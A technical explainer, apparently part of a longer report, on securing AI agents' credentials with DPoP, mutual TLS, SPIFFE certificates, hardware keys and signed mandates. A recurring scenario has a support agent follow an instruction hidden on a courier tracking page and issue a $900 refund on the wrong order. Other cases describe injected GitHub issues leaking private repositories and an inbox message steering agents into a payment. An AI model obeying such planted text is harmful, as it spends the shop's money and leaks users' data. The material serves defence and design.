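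For MCP, a client could instead sign the headers that repeat parts of the body. Signing `Mcp-Name` ties the signature to one tool, because the server must reject a body that names a different tool. A server can also mark arguments to be copied into headers, and signing those headers would tie the signature to the order and the amount too. MCP allows this for text, true-or-false values and whole numbers, but not decimals, so the tool would have to take the amount as 4,000 cents. Hashing the whole body is simpler unless a gateway needs to check the call without reading the body.

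The IETF's workload identity group, WIMSE, is working on both kinds of signature. *Workload Proof Token (WPT)* (Campbell and Schwenkschuster, 2025) lists HTTP Message Signatures as a separate document alongside the group's own proof token and mutual TLS. The proof token is closer to DPoP. A program gets an identity token that contains its name and public key, then signs a short proof for each request. The proof mainly contains the target address, an expiry time, a random identifier and a hash of the identity token (Campbell and Schwenkschuster, 2026, *WIMSE Workload Proof Token*).

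The WIMSE proof covers even less of the request than a DPoP proof, because it leaves out the method as well as the body. An attacker who captured a proof for reading order 1187 could use it to delete the order, if the server allows both operations at the same address. Campbell and Schwenkschuster acknowledge that the proof doesn't protect against a malicious intermediary that alters requests. They allow extra fields, such as a hash of the body, but tell recipients to ignore any they don't understand.

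The WIMSE proof can cover the amount indirectly. If the request includes a transaction token, the proof must contain the token's hash, which ties the proof to the signed order number and amount. This helps only between services inside pay.example, because the transaction token doesn't exist until the agent's request has arrived.

Two proposals from individuals would extend DPoP beyond HTTP. *JSON Web Token (JWT) Profile for OAuth 2.0 Enveloped Proof of Possession* (Ambekar, 2026) puts the access token inside the signed proof, so that both travel in one header. The design, EPOP, responds to a real difficulty with DPoP, since every gateway on the way has to forward the `DPoP` header and many remove headers they don't recognise. When a gateway removes the header, a server that follows RFC 9449 will refuse the bound token because it has no proof, so the shop would see its calls fail, whereas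 Ambekar describes the protection as failing silently. EPOP has little effect on size. By Ambekar's figures, with the compact Ed25519 signature algorithm, an opaque token and its proof shrink from 599 bytes to 553, while a JWT and its proof grow from 1,030 to 1,128.

An EPOP proof can name the target and the action. In Ambekar's example for MCP, these are a file server and `tools/call`, so the proof doesn't fix which tool the agent calls or with what arguments. EPOP also replaces the server's nonce with one that the client calculates from its public key, the proof's identifier, the time and a value that the server publishes. This saves a round trip but gives up much of the protection against proofs made in advance, because an attacker who can use the key briefly can calculate future nonces. Ambekar recommends changing the published value regularly to limit this risk. EPOP doesn't yet cover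 the OAuth method that lets a program get a token for itself without a user, which an agent like the shop's would probably need.

*Application-Agnostic Demonstration Proof of Possession (DPoP) Framework* (Nandakumar and Jennings, 2025) replaces the method and address with an object whose fields each protocol defines. An MCP version could require the tool's name and a hash of its arguments, which would close the gap. However, the draft defines fields only for a streaming media protocol, and that version of the draft expired in March 2026.

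| Method of signing | HTTP method | Address | Tool and arguments in the body | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPoP | Yes | Yes, without the query string | No | Standard since 2023 |
| DPoP with an extra field | Yes | Yes, without the query string | Yes, if the server checks the field | Allowed, but no common field |
| HTTP Message Signatures | If the sender includes it | If the sender includes it | Yes, through a hash of the body | Standard since 2024 |
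| WIMSE proof token | No | Normally, without the query string | No | Working-group draft |
| EPOP | Optional | Optional | No | Individual draft |
| Generic DPoP | Depends on the protocol | Depends on the protocol | Possible, but not defined for MCP | Individual draft, expired |

A company can also leave the proof unchanged and get a narrower token for each call, with the order and the $40 limit in the token's `authorization_details`. The proof contains a hash of that token, so an attacker who changes the request body to $900 can't use the proof with a broader token that would allow that amount. An attacker who captures both the token and the proof can at most repeat the same refund, and a record of used identifiers prevents that. The same approach works for MCP if the token names the tool and the permitted arguments.

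This uses only finished standards, but the runtime has to request a token for every call, and an attacker can still change anything the token doesn't specify. It is probably the best choice at present for payments and deletions. A hash of the request body covers more, and makes sense where one company runs both the agent and the tool.

None of these signatures restrains a hijacked agent. If the model generates a call for a $900 refund, the runtime will sign a request body containing that amount.

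### When a server ignores the binding

A bound token is safer than a bearer token only at servers that check the binding. A server written before DPoP will probably accept a bound token as an ordinary bearer token, as Fett and colleagues acknowledge. Under the JWT rules, servers are supposed to ignore fields they don't recognise, and an old server doesn't recognise `cnf`.

Suppose pay.example has added DPoP to its current API but keeps an older version running for a few long-standing partners, and both accept tokens with the same audience. The thief who found the token at 10:05 sends it to the older version, with no proof:

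```
Authorization: Bearer eyJhbGci...
```

The older version finds nothing wrong with the token and makes the refund. The thief has the full 55 minutes again.

Fett and colleagues also see an advantage in this behaviour, because a company can start issuing bound tokens and then upgrade its servers one at a time. In the meantime, clients can keep sending those tokens to the older servers as bearer tokens. However, the company may believe it is protected before the upgrade is finished, or may never finish it.

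A server that supports both DPoP and bearer tokens must check every bearer token for `cnf` so that it can reject a DPoP-bound token sent as a bearer token. If a developer adds code for DPoP but leaves the old bearer code unchanged, a thief can avoid the new checks by changing `DPoP` to `Bearer` in the `Authorization` header. The same weakness can appear behind a gateway that checks the proof and then passes only the token to internal services. Anyone who copies the token from one of those services can use it at the others.

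WIMSE forbids using its identity token as a bearer token, and its proof takes up the `Authorization` header, so there is no bearer token there for an older server to accept. With EPOP, a thief can still decode the proof, take out the access token and send it by itself to an older server that accepts bearer tokens.

The authorization server can reduce the risk by giving upgraded and older services different audiences, so that the older ones reject tokens meant for the upgraded ones. Engineers can also find endpoints that don't check the binding by sending a valid bound token to every endpoint as a bearer token, without a proof, and seeing which ones accept it.

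## Mutual TLS: binding the token to the connection

A client can prove that it holds a private key when it opens the encrypted connection, instead of signing every request. Transport Layer Security (TLS) is the encryption behind HTTPS. In mutual TLS (mTLS), the client proves its identity during connection setup, as the server always does. The server then accepts a token bound to a client only if that client opened the connection.

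### What the client proves

When the runtime connects to pay.example, they first exchange messages, called a handshake, to agree on encryption keys. In an ordinary handshake, only pay.example identifies itself. It sends a certificate, a signed document that links its name to a public key, and signs the handshake messages so far to show that it holds the matching private key.

With mTLS, pay.example also requests a certificate from the runtime. The runtime sends three messages in response. `Certificate` contains the runtime's certificate, `CertificateVerify` contains its signature over the handshake so far, and `Finished` confirms that both sides saw the same messages and have the same encryption keys. Anything that later arrives on the connection must come from a party with those keys, so the runtime doesn't have to sign each request.

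A certificate is public, so a thief gains little by copying one. The signature covers fresh random values from pay.example, so malicious code can't prepare signatures in advance the way it can prepare DPoP proofs. The signature also covers the server's certificate, so labels.example can't reuse the runtime's signature to connect to pay.example.

However, a client can reconnect without proving again that it holds the private key, if the server gave it a session ticket after an earlier handshake. The IETF's current TLS 1.3 standard limits each ticket to seven days but lets servers keep issuing new ones. It recommends also limiting the total time a client can keep resuming, taking into account the certificate's lifetime and the time since the client last signed. An attacker who copied a ticket and its secret from the runtime's memory might resume the session elsewhere without the private key.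 A server that makes refunds should therefore keep tickets very short-lived or not issue them.

### The hash in the token

Campbell, Bradley and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Mutual-TLS Client Authentication and Certificate-Bound Access Tokens* (RFC 8705), defined how to tie a token to a certificate. The runtime opens an mTLS connection to login.example and requests a token. The authorization server computes a SHA-256 hash of the runtime's whole certificate and puts it in the token, in a field called `x5t#S256`:

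```
{
  "iss": "https://login.example",
  "sub": "support-agent",
  "aud": "https://pay.example",
  "scope": "refunds:write",
  "iat": 1796464800,
  "exp": 1796468400,
  "cnf": {"x5t#S256": "Vd3yN8qLk2Rz..."}
}
```

To refund $40 on order 1187, the runtime opens an mTLS connection to pay.example with the same certificate and sends the token in the usual `Authorization: Bearer` header. The application at pay.example gets the certificate from its TLS software, hashes it and compares the result with the hash in the token. If they differ, it returns a 401 error. If the token is opaque, the application gets the expected hash through introspection, as it does for DPoP.

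Suppose a thief finds this token in a log at 10:05. If they connect with their own certificate, its hash doesn't match the one in the token. If they present a copy of the runtime's certificate, they can't sign the handshake because they don't have the runtime's private key.

As with DPoP, the binding gives no protection at a server that ignores `cnf`. A missing binding is also harder to notice than with DPoP. If the runtime requests a token without using its certificate, RFC 8705 allows the authorization server either to return an error or to issue an ordinary unbound token. A DPoP client can detect an unbound token from its type, but RFC 8705 defines no separate type for bound tokens.

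### Authenticating the client and binding the token

The same handshake with the authorization server at login.example can both authenticate the client and supply the certificate to which the server binds the token. RFC 8705 allows either use without the other.

The client can authenticate with a certificate from an authority that login.example trusts. The server checks the chain of signatures back to that authority and compares the name in the certificate with the one it has on record. Alternatively, the client can register a self-signed certificate, and the server then looks for an exact match. An authorization server could authenticate the support agent either way and still give it a plain bearer token.

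Binding a token without authenticating the client suits an app on a laptop, because the app has no credentials of its own. The app creates a certificate and uses it with both the authorization server and the resource server. The authorization server can't verify who made the certificate, but it can bind the token so that only the holder of the same key can use it later.

pay.example doesn't need to know who issued the certificate either, because it relies on the authorization server for the client's identity and uses the handshake only as proof of possession. An outside service can therefore accept certificate-bound tokens from the shop without trusting the shop's certificate authority.

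### How a program gets its certificate

If an engineer copied a certificate and its private key onto each machine by hand, the key would be another long-lived secret to steal. SPIFFE, the workload identity standard, avoids this by having software verify a program's identity and issue it a short-lived certificate. *SPIRE Concepts* explains how SPIRE, an implementation of SPIFFE, does this.

First, an engineer registers the program. In simplified form, the entry for the support agent might be:

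```
identity:  spiffe://shop.example/agent/support
machine:   a node in the shop's production cluster
process:   Kubernetes service account "support-agent"
```

SPIRE has a central server, which signs certificates, and a small program on every machine, which SPIFFE calls an agent although it has nothing to do with AI. A certificate reaches the runtime in four steps:

1. The local SPIRE program proves which machine it is on. On Amazon Web Services, it sends the central server an identity document from Amazon, and the server asks Amazon to confirm it. Elsewhere it might use a key in the machine's security chip or a token that works only once.
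2. The central server gives the local program its own certificate and the entries for programs that may run on that machine. The local program requests certificates for those entries and stores them.
3. The runtime asks for its identity through a local socket, a channel between programs on the same machine. It doesn't present a password or key. The local program asks the operating system which process is calling, then looks up details such as its user ID, file path or Kubernetes service account.
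4. If those details match an entry, the runtime receives the certificate for that entry, which it can use with the matching private key.

These checks establish where and how a process is running. They don't show that the model inside it is behaving properly, and a process with a malicious library loaded into its runtime would still pass. SPIRE also can't distinguish two customer sessions in one process. To give each session its own identity, the shop would have to run each in a separate process or container with its own registration entry.

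Cloud providers can handle the certificates and token binding for their customers. According to Google Cloud's *Agent Identity overview*, the platform gives each deployed agent a SPIFFE identity and a 24-hour certificate, and binds the agent's tokens for Google Cloud services to that certificate.

A program can also use its SPIFFE certificate to authenticate to an authorization server. The IETF working-group draft *OAuth SPIFFE Client Authentication* (Schwenkschuster, Kasselmann et al., 2026) sets out rules for this. The authorization server must already have the public keys for the shop's SPIFFE identities. It must not rely on the operating system's list of trusted authorities, because any authority on that list could then issue a certificate in the support agent's name.

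### Asking for a certificate before seeing the token

A client sends a certificate only if the server asks for one during the handshake. The token arrives afterwards, inside the first request, so pay.example can't use it to decide whether to ask for a certificate.

The server could ask every client for a certificate and let those without one continue. But if people also visit pay.example in a browser, many would see a window asking them to choose a certificate, and few would know what to do. Campbell and colleagues expect servers to require certificates for everything or to use a separate host or port, such as `mtls.pay.example`. An authorization server can list its separate addresses under `mtls_endpoint_aliases` in its published settings, so an agent can find them automatically.

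TLS 1.3 lets a server ask for a client certificate after the handshake if the client has said it supports this, but RFC 8705 doesn't provide for it, and HTTP/2, which is widely used, forbids it. *TLS Flag* (Hoyland, 2025) proposed a signal with which a client could say at the start of the handshake that it has a certificate. pay.example could then ask agents for certificates without asking browsers. The IETF lists the draft as expired.

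A connection has one client certificate at a time, so a runtime that gives each session its own identity needs a separate connection for each session. With DPoP, requests signed with different keys can share one connection.

### Proxies that end the connection

Many services sit behind a load balancer or other proxy that decrypts incoming traffic. The runtime's mTLS connection ends at that proxy, which opens a second connection to the application. The application therefore can't check the token's binding to the runtime's certificate unless the proxy forwards that certificate.

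RFC 8705 doesn't specify how the proxy should do this. Campbell and Bishop (2023), in *Client-Cert HTTP Header Field*, described a common format, RFC 9440, in which the proxy adds the certificate to each request:

```
POST /orders/1187/refunds HTTP/1.1
Host: pay.example
Authorization: Bearer eyJhbGci...
Client-Cert: :MIIBqDCC...:
Content-Type: application/json

{"amount": 40.00}
```

The application hashes the certificate in the header and compares the result with the token, but it can no longer check that the client holds the private key. Suppose a thief has the token and a copy of the runtime's certificate, perhaps from a log behind the proxy that recorded both headers. The thief puts the certificate in a `Client-Cert` header and sends it with the token to the proxy. If the proxy forwards that header unchanged, the hash matches and the thief gets a refund without the key.

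Campbell and Bishop therefore require the proxy to remove or overwrite any copy of the header that a client sends, even on connections without a client certificate. The application must accept the header only from a trusted proxy, over a connection that nobody else can read or alter. Skipping these steps is dangerous because legitimate requests still work, so nothing looks wrong. Engineers can test for the mistake by sending a bound token with a forged header and no client certificate.

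Proxies don't all use the same header. A feature request from May 2026, *Support RFC 9440 (Client-Cert / Client-Cert-Chain) HTTP header fields* (Good First Issue, 2026), notes that the open-source proxy Envoy uses only its own header, so engineers often have to do the integration themselves. Curity's *Harden OAuth Client Credentials with SPIFFE X509 SVIDs*, a vendor tutorial, does this with a short script that makes Envoy copy the certificate into a header called `x-client-certificate`. The script doesn't remove any header of that name that the caller has already sent, so another component has to remove it.

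Some TLS software doesn't keep the client's certificate when it resumes a session from a ticket, so the proxy has nothing to put in the header and valid requests may fail. Campbell and Bishop advise proxies that use such software to turn off resumption for clients with certificates.

An attacker who controls the proxy can invent a request, attach the runtime's certificate and send it to the application at any time until the certificate-bound token expires. If the token were DPoP-bound instead and the application checked the proofs itself, the attacker could only alter genuine requests.

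Agents often have a proxy at their own end as well. A broker that adds credentials to a request terminates the runtime's TLS connection and opens another, so pay.example receives the broker's certificate. The simplest solution is for the broker to request the token with its own certificate. This binds the token to the broker, which is appropriate if the agent should never hold a usable token.

### When the certificate changes

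The hash covers the whole certificate, including its serial number and expiry date. Renewing the certificate therefore changes the hash, even if the name and key stay the same, and a token bound to the old certificate no longer matches. SecureW2's *Workload Identity*, a vendor guide, notes that companies can change SPIFFE's usual one-hour certificate lifetime. If the shop keeps that lifetime and SPIRE replaces each certificate halfway through, the hash changes every 30 minutes.

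| Time | Event | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 09:40 | SPIRE issues certificate A, valid until 10:40 | |
| 10:00 | The runtime gets a token bound to A, valid until 11:00 | |
| 10:04 | The runtime opens a connection with A and requests a refund | pay.example accepts it |
| 10:10 | SPIRE replaces A with certificate B | |
| 10:12 | The runtime sends a request over the connection from 10:04 | pay.example accepts it |
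| 10:15 | The runtime opens a new connection with B | pay.example rejects the token |

The token fails 45 minutes before it expires. The request at 10:12 succeeds because pay.example checks the token against that connection's certificate, which is still A. The fault can therefore look random, with some calls succeeding and others failing within the same minute.

How often this happens depends on the lifetimes of the certificate and the token. If certificates change every 30 minutes and the runtime uses each token until it expires, a change will interrupt every one-hour token, about half of 15-minute tokens (the lifetime in Curity's example), and about one in 30 one-minute tokens.

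The usual remedy is to treat the 401 error as if the token had expired, request a new token with certificate B and try again. Retrying a refund is safe here because pay.example rejected the first request before paying anything. The runtime can also avoid the error by requesting new tokens as soon as its certificate changes.

When its certificate changes, a client that login.example recognises by the name in the certificate can easily get a new token, because the name stays the same and its refresh tokens still work. For a client with no credentials of its own, Campbell and colleagues recommend binding the refresh token to the certificate as well, so a person may need to approve access again after the change.

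Another option is to keep certificate A for existing tokens and use B for new ones. This works only until A expires at 10:40, so login.example would have to issue tokens that expire before A does. Both ends would also have to keep careful track of which certificate goes with which token. Broadcom's *OTK*, a support article, describes a customer with two overlapping certificates whose authorization server cached a certificate's hash for 30 seconds. When the client used the second certificate to request a token within those 30 seconds, the server bound the token to the first, and the API rejected it.

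Running several copies of an agent causes the same failure, even without a renewal. Curity points out that each copy of a service in a Kubernetes cluster has its own certificate, so if five copies share a stored token, it works for only one of them.

A DPoP token doesn't have this problem, because it contains a hash of the public key alone. The runtime can keep one DPoP key while SPIRE replaces its certificates, although a thief can use a longer-lived key for longer.

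### Choosing between DPoP and mutual TLS

| | DPoP | Mutual TLS |
|---|---|---|
| Layer | HTTP, with a proof in each request | TLS, with a proof in the handshake |
| What is covered | The method and address, but not the body | The whole request, but only as far as the server or proxy that decrypts it |
| Replay protection | Time limits, a record of used proofs, and nonces if the server requires them | Fresh values in each full handshake, so nobody can replay a captured handshake to open a new connection |
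| Behind proxies | Works if proxies forward the proof and the application knows its public address | Works only if the proxy reports the certificate safely |
| Third-party APIs | The provider has to add checks to its software | The provider also has to request certificates and configure its proxies |
| Key management | The client makes its own key pair and can keep it when tokens change | Something has to issue and renew certificates, and each renewal breaks existing tokens |

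mTLS is usually the better choice for an agent that calls services inside one organisation, because the same engineers control the agent, the services and every proxy between them, and they may already use mTLS for other programs. Many companies run a service mesh, a layer of small proxies that handle connections between programs. With a mesh, the runtime can send a plain HTTP request to the proxy beside it, which sets up the mTLS connection and manages the certificates. Kasselman and colleagues also favour mTLS where a service needs both an encrypted connection and a short-lived workload identity, but warn that proxies, gateways and serverless platforms can hide that identity.

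DPoP suits an agent that calls outside services better than mTLS does. The shop can't reconfigure a supplier's load balancer, and the supplier may not want a separate host for certificates. mTLS between organisations can also require each side to recognise the other's certificates. Microsoft's *Google Cloud Federation* describes how connections from agents on Google Cloud to Azure fail unless an engineer has first arranged for the agent to receive the keys that verify Azure's certificates. Most outside services support neither DPoP nor mTLS, and for those a broker that keeps the token is more useful.

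Some deployments use both because the mTLS connection ends before the request reaches its destination. In Google Cloud's *Context-Aware Access agent security*, an agent connects to Google's Agent Gateway with mTLS and a certificate-bound token. The gateway checks whether the agent may use the service it requests, but the mTLS connection ends there, so Google Cloud's APIs need other evidence that the request comes from that agent.

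DPoP provides the proof of possession. When a company deploys the agent, Google creates a key pair and puts an encrypted DPoP proof in the agent's token. Each time the agent calls an API, the gateway obtains a second proof, and Google checks that the same private key signed both. Unlike in ordinary DPoP, where the client signs its own proofs, Google manages the key and the gateway can request a proof. The second proof may therefore offer little protection if an attacker takes over the gateway.

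Google enforces both bindings by default, but a developer can turn the policy off with an environment variable, for example to let several agents share a token. The bound tokens are for Google Cloud's own services. For outside tools, the agent uses API keys or OAuth tokens from Google's credential vault.

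## Where the private key is kept, and what a hijacked agent can still do

A DPoP proof or a mutual-TLS handshake shows that someone used the right private key. Both protect the agent only if an attacker can't use that key, and neither protocol can check this. An attacker might copy the key and use it elsewhere, or get their own requests signed with it where it is kept.

Suppose a poisoned library lets an attacker run code in the support agent's runtime from 10:05 until 10:20, when the shop notices and shuts the machine down. If the attacker copied the key, they can keep signing from their own computer until the shop replaces the key. If they could only request signatures, their access ends when the machine shuts down, except that they can still use any proofs they prepared for servers that don't use nonces.

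Fett and colleagues state that DPoP's security is no longer guaranteed once an attacker runs code alongside the client. Even if the key can't leave the machine, the attacker can create proofs while the client is online and send them from that machine or another. Fifteen minutes may be enough time to steal data, since the Drift thief's export from Cloudflare took less than four.

### Four places to keep the key

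The simplest place to keep the private key is the runtime's own memory, perhaps with a copy in a file. Any code in the runtime can then read the key, and a crash report or backup may contain it. Binding the token to the key still helps against someone who finds the token in a log, because request logs don't normally include private keys.

Engineers can move the key to a separate signing process. The runtime sends this process the contents of each proof and gets a signature back, much as `ssh-agent` works for remote logins. An attacker in the runtime can also request signatures but can't read the key, provided the operating system keeps the two processes apart. That separation may be weak if both run under the same user account, so the signing process should have its own.

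The operating system's key store works similarly. A developer marks the key as non-exportable, and the operating system signs on request. It may check which program made the request, but a poisoned library inside the runtime would pass that check because it is part of the permitted program. If the store protects the key only in software, an attacker who takes over the operating system may still be able to extract the key.

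The private key can be kept in a hardware chip, such as the Trusted Platform Module (TPM) in many computers or Apple's Secure Enclave. The chip generates the key and signs with it internally, so even an administrator can't read the key out. But the chip usually receives only a hash to sign, so it can't distinguish a $40 refund from a $900 one. Signing can also be slow. If each signature takes 100 milliseconds, an agent using DPoP can make at most ten requests a second with that chip.

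| Where the key is | What code in the runtime can do | What copying the key requires |
|---|---|---|
| Runtime's memory | Copy the key | Nothing more |
| Separate signing process | Request signatures | Access to that process's memory or files |
| Operating system's key store, in software | Request signatures | Usually, control of the operating system |
| Dedicated hardware | Request signatures | A flaw in the hardware or a physical attack on it |

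Moving the key out of the runtime's memory provides most of the added protection against an attacker confined to the runtime. The stronger options mainly protect against an attacker who also takes over the rest of the machine. This order ranks the options only by how hard the key is to copy. A signing process can inspect a request before signing it, which key stores and chips generally don't do, so it makes sense to put a signing process in front of a hardware key.

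None of this helps if the attacker uses a different key. Fett and colleagues describe how malicious code can replace the client's cryptographic functions, so that the authorization server binds new tokens to a key pair the attacker made. The attacker can then use those tokens from another computer, even when the client is offline, without using the hardware key. To prevent this, login.example could keep a list of approved public keys for the support agent and refuse to bind the agent's tokens to any other key.

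Binding also depends on the signature algorithm, because an attacker who could forge signatures would not need the private key. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the algorithms and are withholding their methods. They said that the findings aren't an immediate threat to the public and don't affect the US government's post-quantum standards, and that they would move their own systems to those standards by the first half of 2027. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, quotes a British official who confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms now in use. The public information doesn't show whether any signature algorithm used for DPoP or TLS is affected, but it gives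 engineers a reason to make sure they can change algorithms, which is harder with hardware. MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems* reports that the US National Security Agency warned that some hardware roots of trust may be difficult or impossible to update after purchase.

### Agent Authenticator: a passkey for agents

*Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) proposes a signing process that uses hardware keys and is modelled on passkeys. A passkey is a key pair, often kept in secure hardware, that a person uses to log in to one website. The browser supplies the site's address for each signature, so a fake site can't get a signature that works at the real site. Agents can't use passkeys on their own because every signature requires a gesture from a person, such as touching a fingerprint sensor.

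In Ganesan's design, the authenticator is a background program outside the agent's user account or sandbox. It keeps a separate hardware key for each agent and service pair. The runtime takes the service's address from the live encrypted connection and passes it to the authenticator, so the model can't choose it. If an attacker tricks the agent into connecting to a fake payment site, the authenticator has no key for that site.

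To register the support agent with pay.example, the authenticator creates a key pair and sends the public key with an attestation, which is evidence of how the hardware protects the private key. The authenticator also shows a manager a draft mandate in plain language. The mandate lists the services the agent may use, the actions it may take, the actions that need fresh approval, the minimum level of key protection and an expiry time. The manager signs the mandate with an ordinary passkey, and pay.example stores it with the agent's public key.

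The agent's hardware key later signs a structure called `AgentData`. For the $40 refund it might contain the following (the layout is illustrative):

```
service:          pay.example
origin:           https://pay.example
challenge:        (a fresh value from pay.example)
credential:       (identifier of the agent's key)
mandate:          (hash of the signed mandate)
assurance level:  AL2
counter:          412
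action:           refund.create, order-1187, 40.00 USD
mb:               true
ha:               false
```

The `mb` flag means the action is within the mandate, and `ha` means a person approved this particular action. If `ha` is true, the agent also sends the approver's passkey signature over a hash of the structure, so an attacker can't reuse a $40 approval for a $900 request.

The assurance level tells pay.example how well the hardware or software protects the key:

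- AL0: a key in software.
- AL1: a key in an operating-system store without hardware isolation, or a cloud workload identity alone.
- AL2: a key in dedicated hardware such as a TPM, with no isolation for the other software on the machine.
- AL3: a key in a trusted execution environment, a protected area of the processor that also isolates the agent's code, with a measurement of the runtime.

The shop could require AL2 for refunds without knowing every manufacturer's format. Before accepting the request, pay.example checks the signature, address, challenge, counter, mandate, action and assurance level, along with any human approval. It then issues a short-lived access token, which DPoP ties to the agent's key. The signed action limits what the agent can do with that token only if pay.example writes the same limits into the token or checks them again when the refund request arrives.

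Under Ganesan's rule, the server revokes a credential if its counter fails to increase, because that is a sign that someone has cloned the key. This may cause trouble for agents, which often make several calls at once. If requests 412 and 413 arrive in the wrong order, a server that applied the rule literally would revoke a legitimate agent's credential.

### What the evidence for it amounts to

Ganesan has not built a full authenticator, so the paper has no measurements of speed, usability or resistance to attack. Ganesan compares the design with five incidents from 2025 and 2026, chosen because each involved a different kind of failure, and informally judges that the design would have blocked three and contained two.

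The strongest argument for hardware keys is the 2025 attack on Nx, a tool for building software. Malicious versions of Nx collected 2,349 credentials from 1,079 developers' machines. If the services that accepted those credentials had accepted only hardware-bound keys, there would have been no usable credentials on disk.

In another incident, an attacker planted instructions in a public GitHub issue, and an agent that read them copied private repositories into a public pull request. Ganesan argues that a mandate naming the permitted repositories would have contained this, but the argument is weaker here. A developer who works on one public and one private repository might reasonably name both, and the agent could then copy from the private one to the public one within its mandate.

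The authenticator signs only for processes it launched and their descendants, so an unrelated malicious program on the same machine cannot get a signature. But coding agents regularly install packages, and a package's installation script may run as a descendant of the agent and could then request any signature the mandate allows. A compromised library inside the runtime could do the same, and could also give the authenticator a false address for the connection.

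Ganesan acknowledges that the process check is a software control that an attacker with administrator access can defeat, and that most desktop operating systems can't attest which process requested a signature. Ganesan also lists the lack of formal proofs, the risk that services could use attestations to track a device, and the need for user studies of approval prompts.

Adoption is another obstacle. Ganesan cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source MCP servers, in which 53% relied on static API keys or personal access tokens and only 8.5% used OAuth. For services that can't accept the new keys, the authenticator would get an older kind of token through a broker and keep it away from the model. The hardware key then protects the agent's connection to the broker, but not the token at the service.

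### Keys that work only under set conditions

A hardware key that nobody can copy may not need frequent replacement. In *Condition-Bounded Credentials for Workload and Agent Identity*, an individual Internet-Draft from July 2026, Nguyen-Huu, Nikitin and O'Leary point out that engineers often replace software keys mainly to limit the damage if someone copies one. They propose a hardware key that the machine can use only while certain conditions hold, for example while it is running approved software with its security settings on.

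If an attacker changes the approved software and the machine detects it, the key cannot be used for the next signature, so nobody has to send a revocation message to every service. The service needs evidence that these conditions control the key, because without it, Nguyen-Huu and colleagues say, the condition is only an assertion.

Losing the key doesn't close connections that are already open. If the runtime opened a mutual-TLS connection to pay.example at 10:04 and the condition fails at 10:10, requests can continue over that connection. Nguyen-Huu and colleagues suggest limiting how long connections last, or sending a separate signal to close them. In August, *Condition-Bound Keys for Mutual-TLS Client Authentication and DPoP* (Nikitin and O'Leary, 2026) extended the idea of tying a key to a condition to DPoP. DPoP handles this case better because every request needs a new signature,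 so the next request after 10:10 would fail.

Many cloud machines have a virtual TPM, whose state may be included in a snapshot or clone of the machine. An attacker who starts the copy elsewhere also has the key. Nguyen-Huu and colleagues therefore count such a key as non-exportable only if the cloud provider ties it to one instance and prevents anyone from restoring an old state. They don't recommend their design for very short-lived programs that share hardware, because signing for every connection would limit throughput.

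For an agent on the user's own computer, one condition could be that the user is present. For a remote agent, the user would instead grant permission for a single request, and that permission would be tied to the remote machine's key. An agent that works overnight needs some permission in advance. Nguyen-Huu and colleagues accept this as a weaker exception, but would keep it short and narrow.

The conditions for using the key concern the machine, its software and sometimes the user's presence. Reading a hostile web page changes none of these, so an agent hijacked that way can keep using its key. The draft describes its mechanism as an input to authentication, not authorization.

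### A valid key and a harmful refund

Suppose the support agent's key is in a TPM and no attacker has code on the machine. A customer asks the agent for $40 back on order 1187. The agent reads the courier's tracking page, follows the instruction hidden there, and requests a $900 refund on order 2291 instead. The runtime attaches the agent's `refunds:write` token, the TPM signs the proof, and pay.example correctly concludes that the request comes from the support agent.

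Fett and colleagues write that a valid DPoP proof is not enough by itself to decide whether to grant access. Surapani and colleagues make the same point about agents, writing that proof of possession makes replay harder but doesn't show that the model chose the tool for an authorized purpose. Workload identity has a similar limit, because it doesn't show which user or task the program is serving.

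In an example from Surapani and colleagues, a user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox. One message contains an instruction to make a payment, and the agent passes it to a finance agent without mentioning that the task was read-only. The finance agent has a valid credential for payments and makes the payment. If both agents had signed every request with hardware keys, every signature would have been valid.

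Gallo (2026), in *Beyond Proof of Possession*, turns this into a mathematical argument. Suppose that on Monday a customer asks for a refund on order 2291, and on Tuesday the tracking page tells the agent to make one during a conversation about order 1187. The agent uses the same key and token on both days. If `Obs(x)` is everything about request `x` that the server takes into account, and `P` is its rule for accepting or refusing, then:

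```
if Obs(Monday) = Obs(Tuesday)
then P(Obs(Monday)) = P(Obs(Tuesday))
```

The proofs have different times and identifiers, but the server can't determine from them whose conversation led to the request. A rule that ignores the difference must accept both refunds or refuse both, and either choice is wrong on one of the two days. A better signature can't solve this, because the server lacks information about how the request arose. A token that reliably contains the missing facts, such as the order the customer selected, lets the server distinguish the two requests, and Gallo doesn't claim that every token has this limitation.

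### Checking the action before signing

The signing process could refuse to sign a request outside the task. Ganesan's authenticator does this by comparing each action with the mandate, and Bu's proposal to the WIMSE group had a similar component. If the mandate covers only order 1187, the authenticator refuses to sign a request for order 2291, whatever the model has read.

This works only if the mandate is narrow enough. A manager won't want to sign a new one for every customer, and might instead approve refunds of up to $50 on any order. The attacker can then request many $50 refunds instead of one for $900. The signer can stop this only if it keeps a record of earlier calls, which neither a key store nor a TPM would do by itself.

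The signer also has to control what the runtime sends. Because an ordinary DPoP signature doesn't cover the body, an attacker running code in the runtime could show the signer a $40 refund, get the signature and then put $900 in the body. To prevent this, either the signature has to cover the amount and pay.example has to check the signed amount against the request, or the signer has to send the request itself, as a broker does.

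Surapani and colleagues describe a trade-off in where to put such checks. A check close to the model can use more information about the task but is easier to bypass, while a check at the service is hard to bypass but often has only the credential holder's identity to work with. A separate signer falls between the two, because the agent can't avoid it for any call that requires the key, but its only information about the task is what someone has written into the mandate.

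### Asking a person

The shop could require a manager's approval for a $900 refund. In Ganesan's design, the authenticator sends a summary to the manager's phone, and the manager's passkey signs that exact action. A hijacked agent can't forge the approval or use it for another refund. The design works the same way whether the agent runs on the manager's laptop or in the cloud.

The signature shows that the manager agreed, but the manager may not know enough to decide. "Refund $900 on order 2291" could seem reasonable to a manager who doesn't know that the customer in this conversation has no connection with order 2291, or that the request followed a visit to a tracking page. Surapani and colleagues recommend showing the operation, its arguments, the kinds of data involved, the permission the user gave and the earlier sources that influenced the agent. The manager should also be able to change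 the amount or narrow the permission, instead of only accepting or refusing.

The runtime can record which pages and messages entered the model's context, but it can't easily determine which one caused the request. After a long task, the list might have fifty entries, and few managers would read it. A specific check by ordinary software, with the result shown at the top, would be more useful. For example, it might show that order 2291 doesn't belong to this customer. With a mismatch like that, the shop could often refuse the refund automatically and leave the manager to review cases that need judgement.

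### Tracing authority back to the original request

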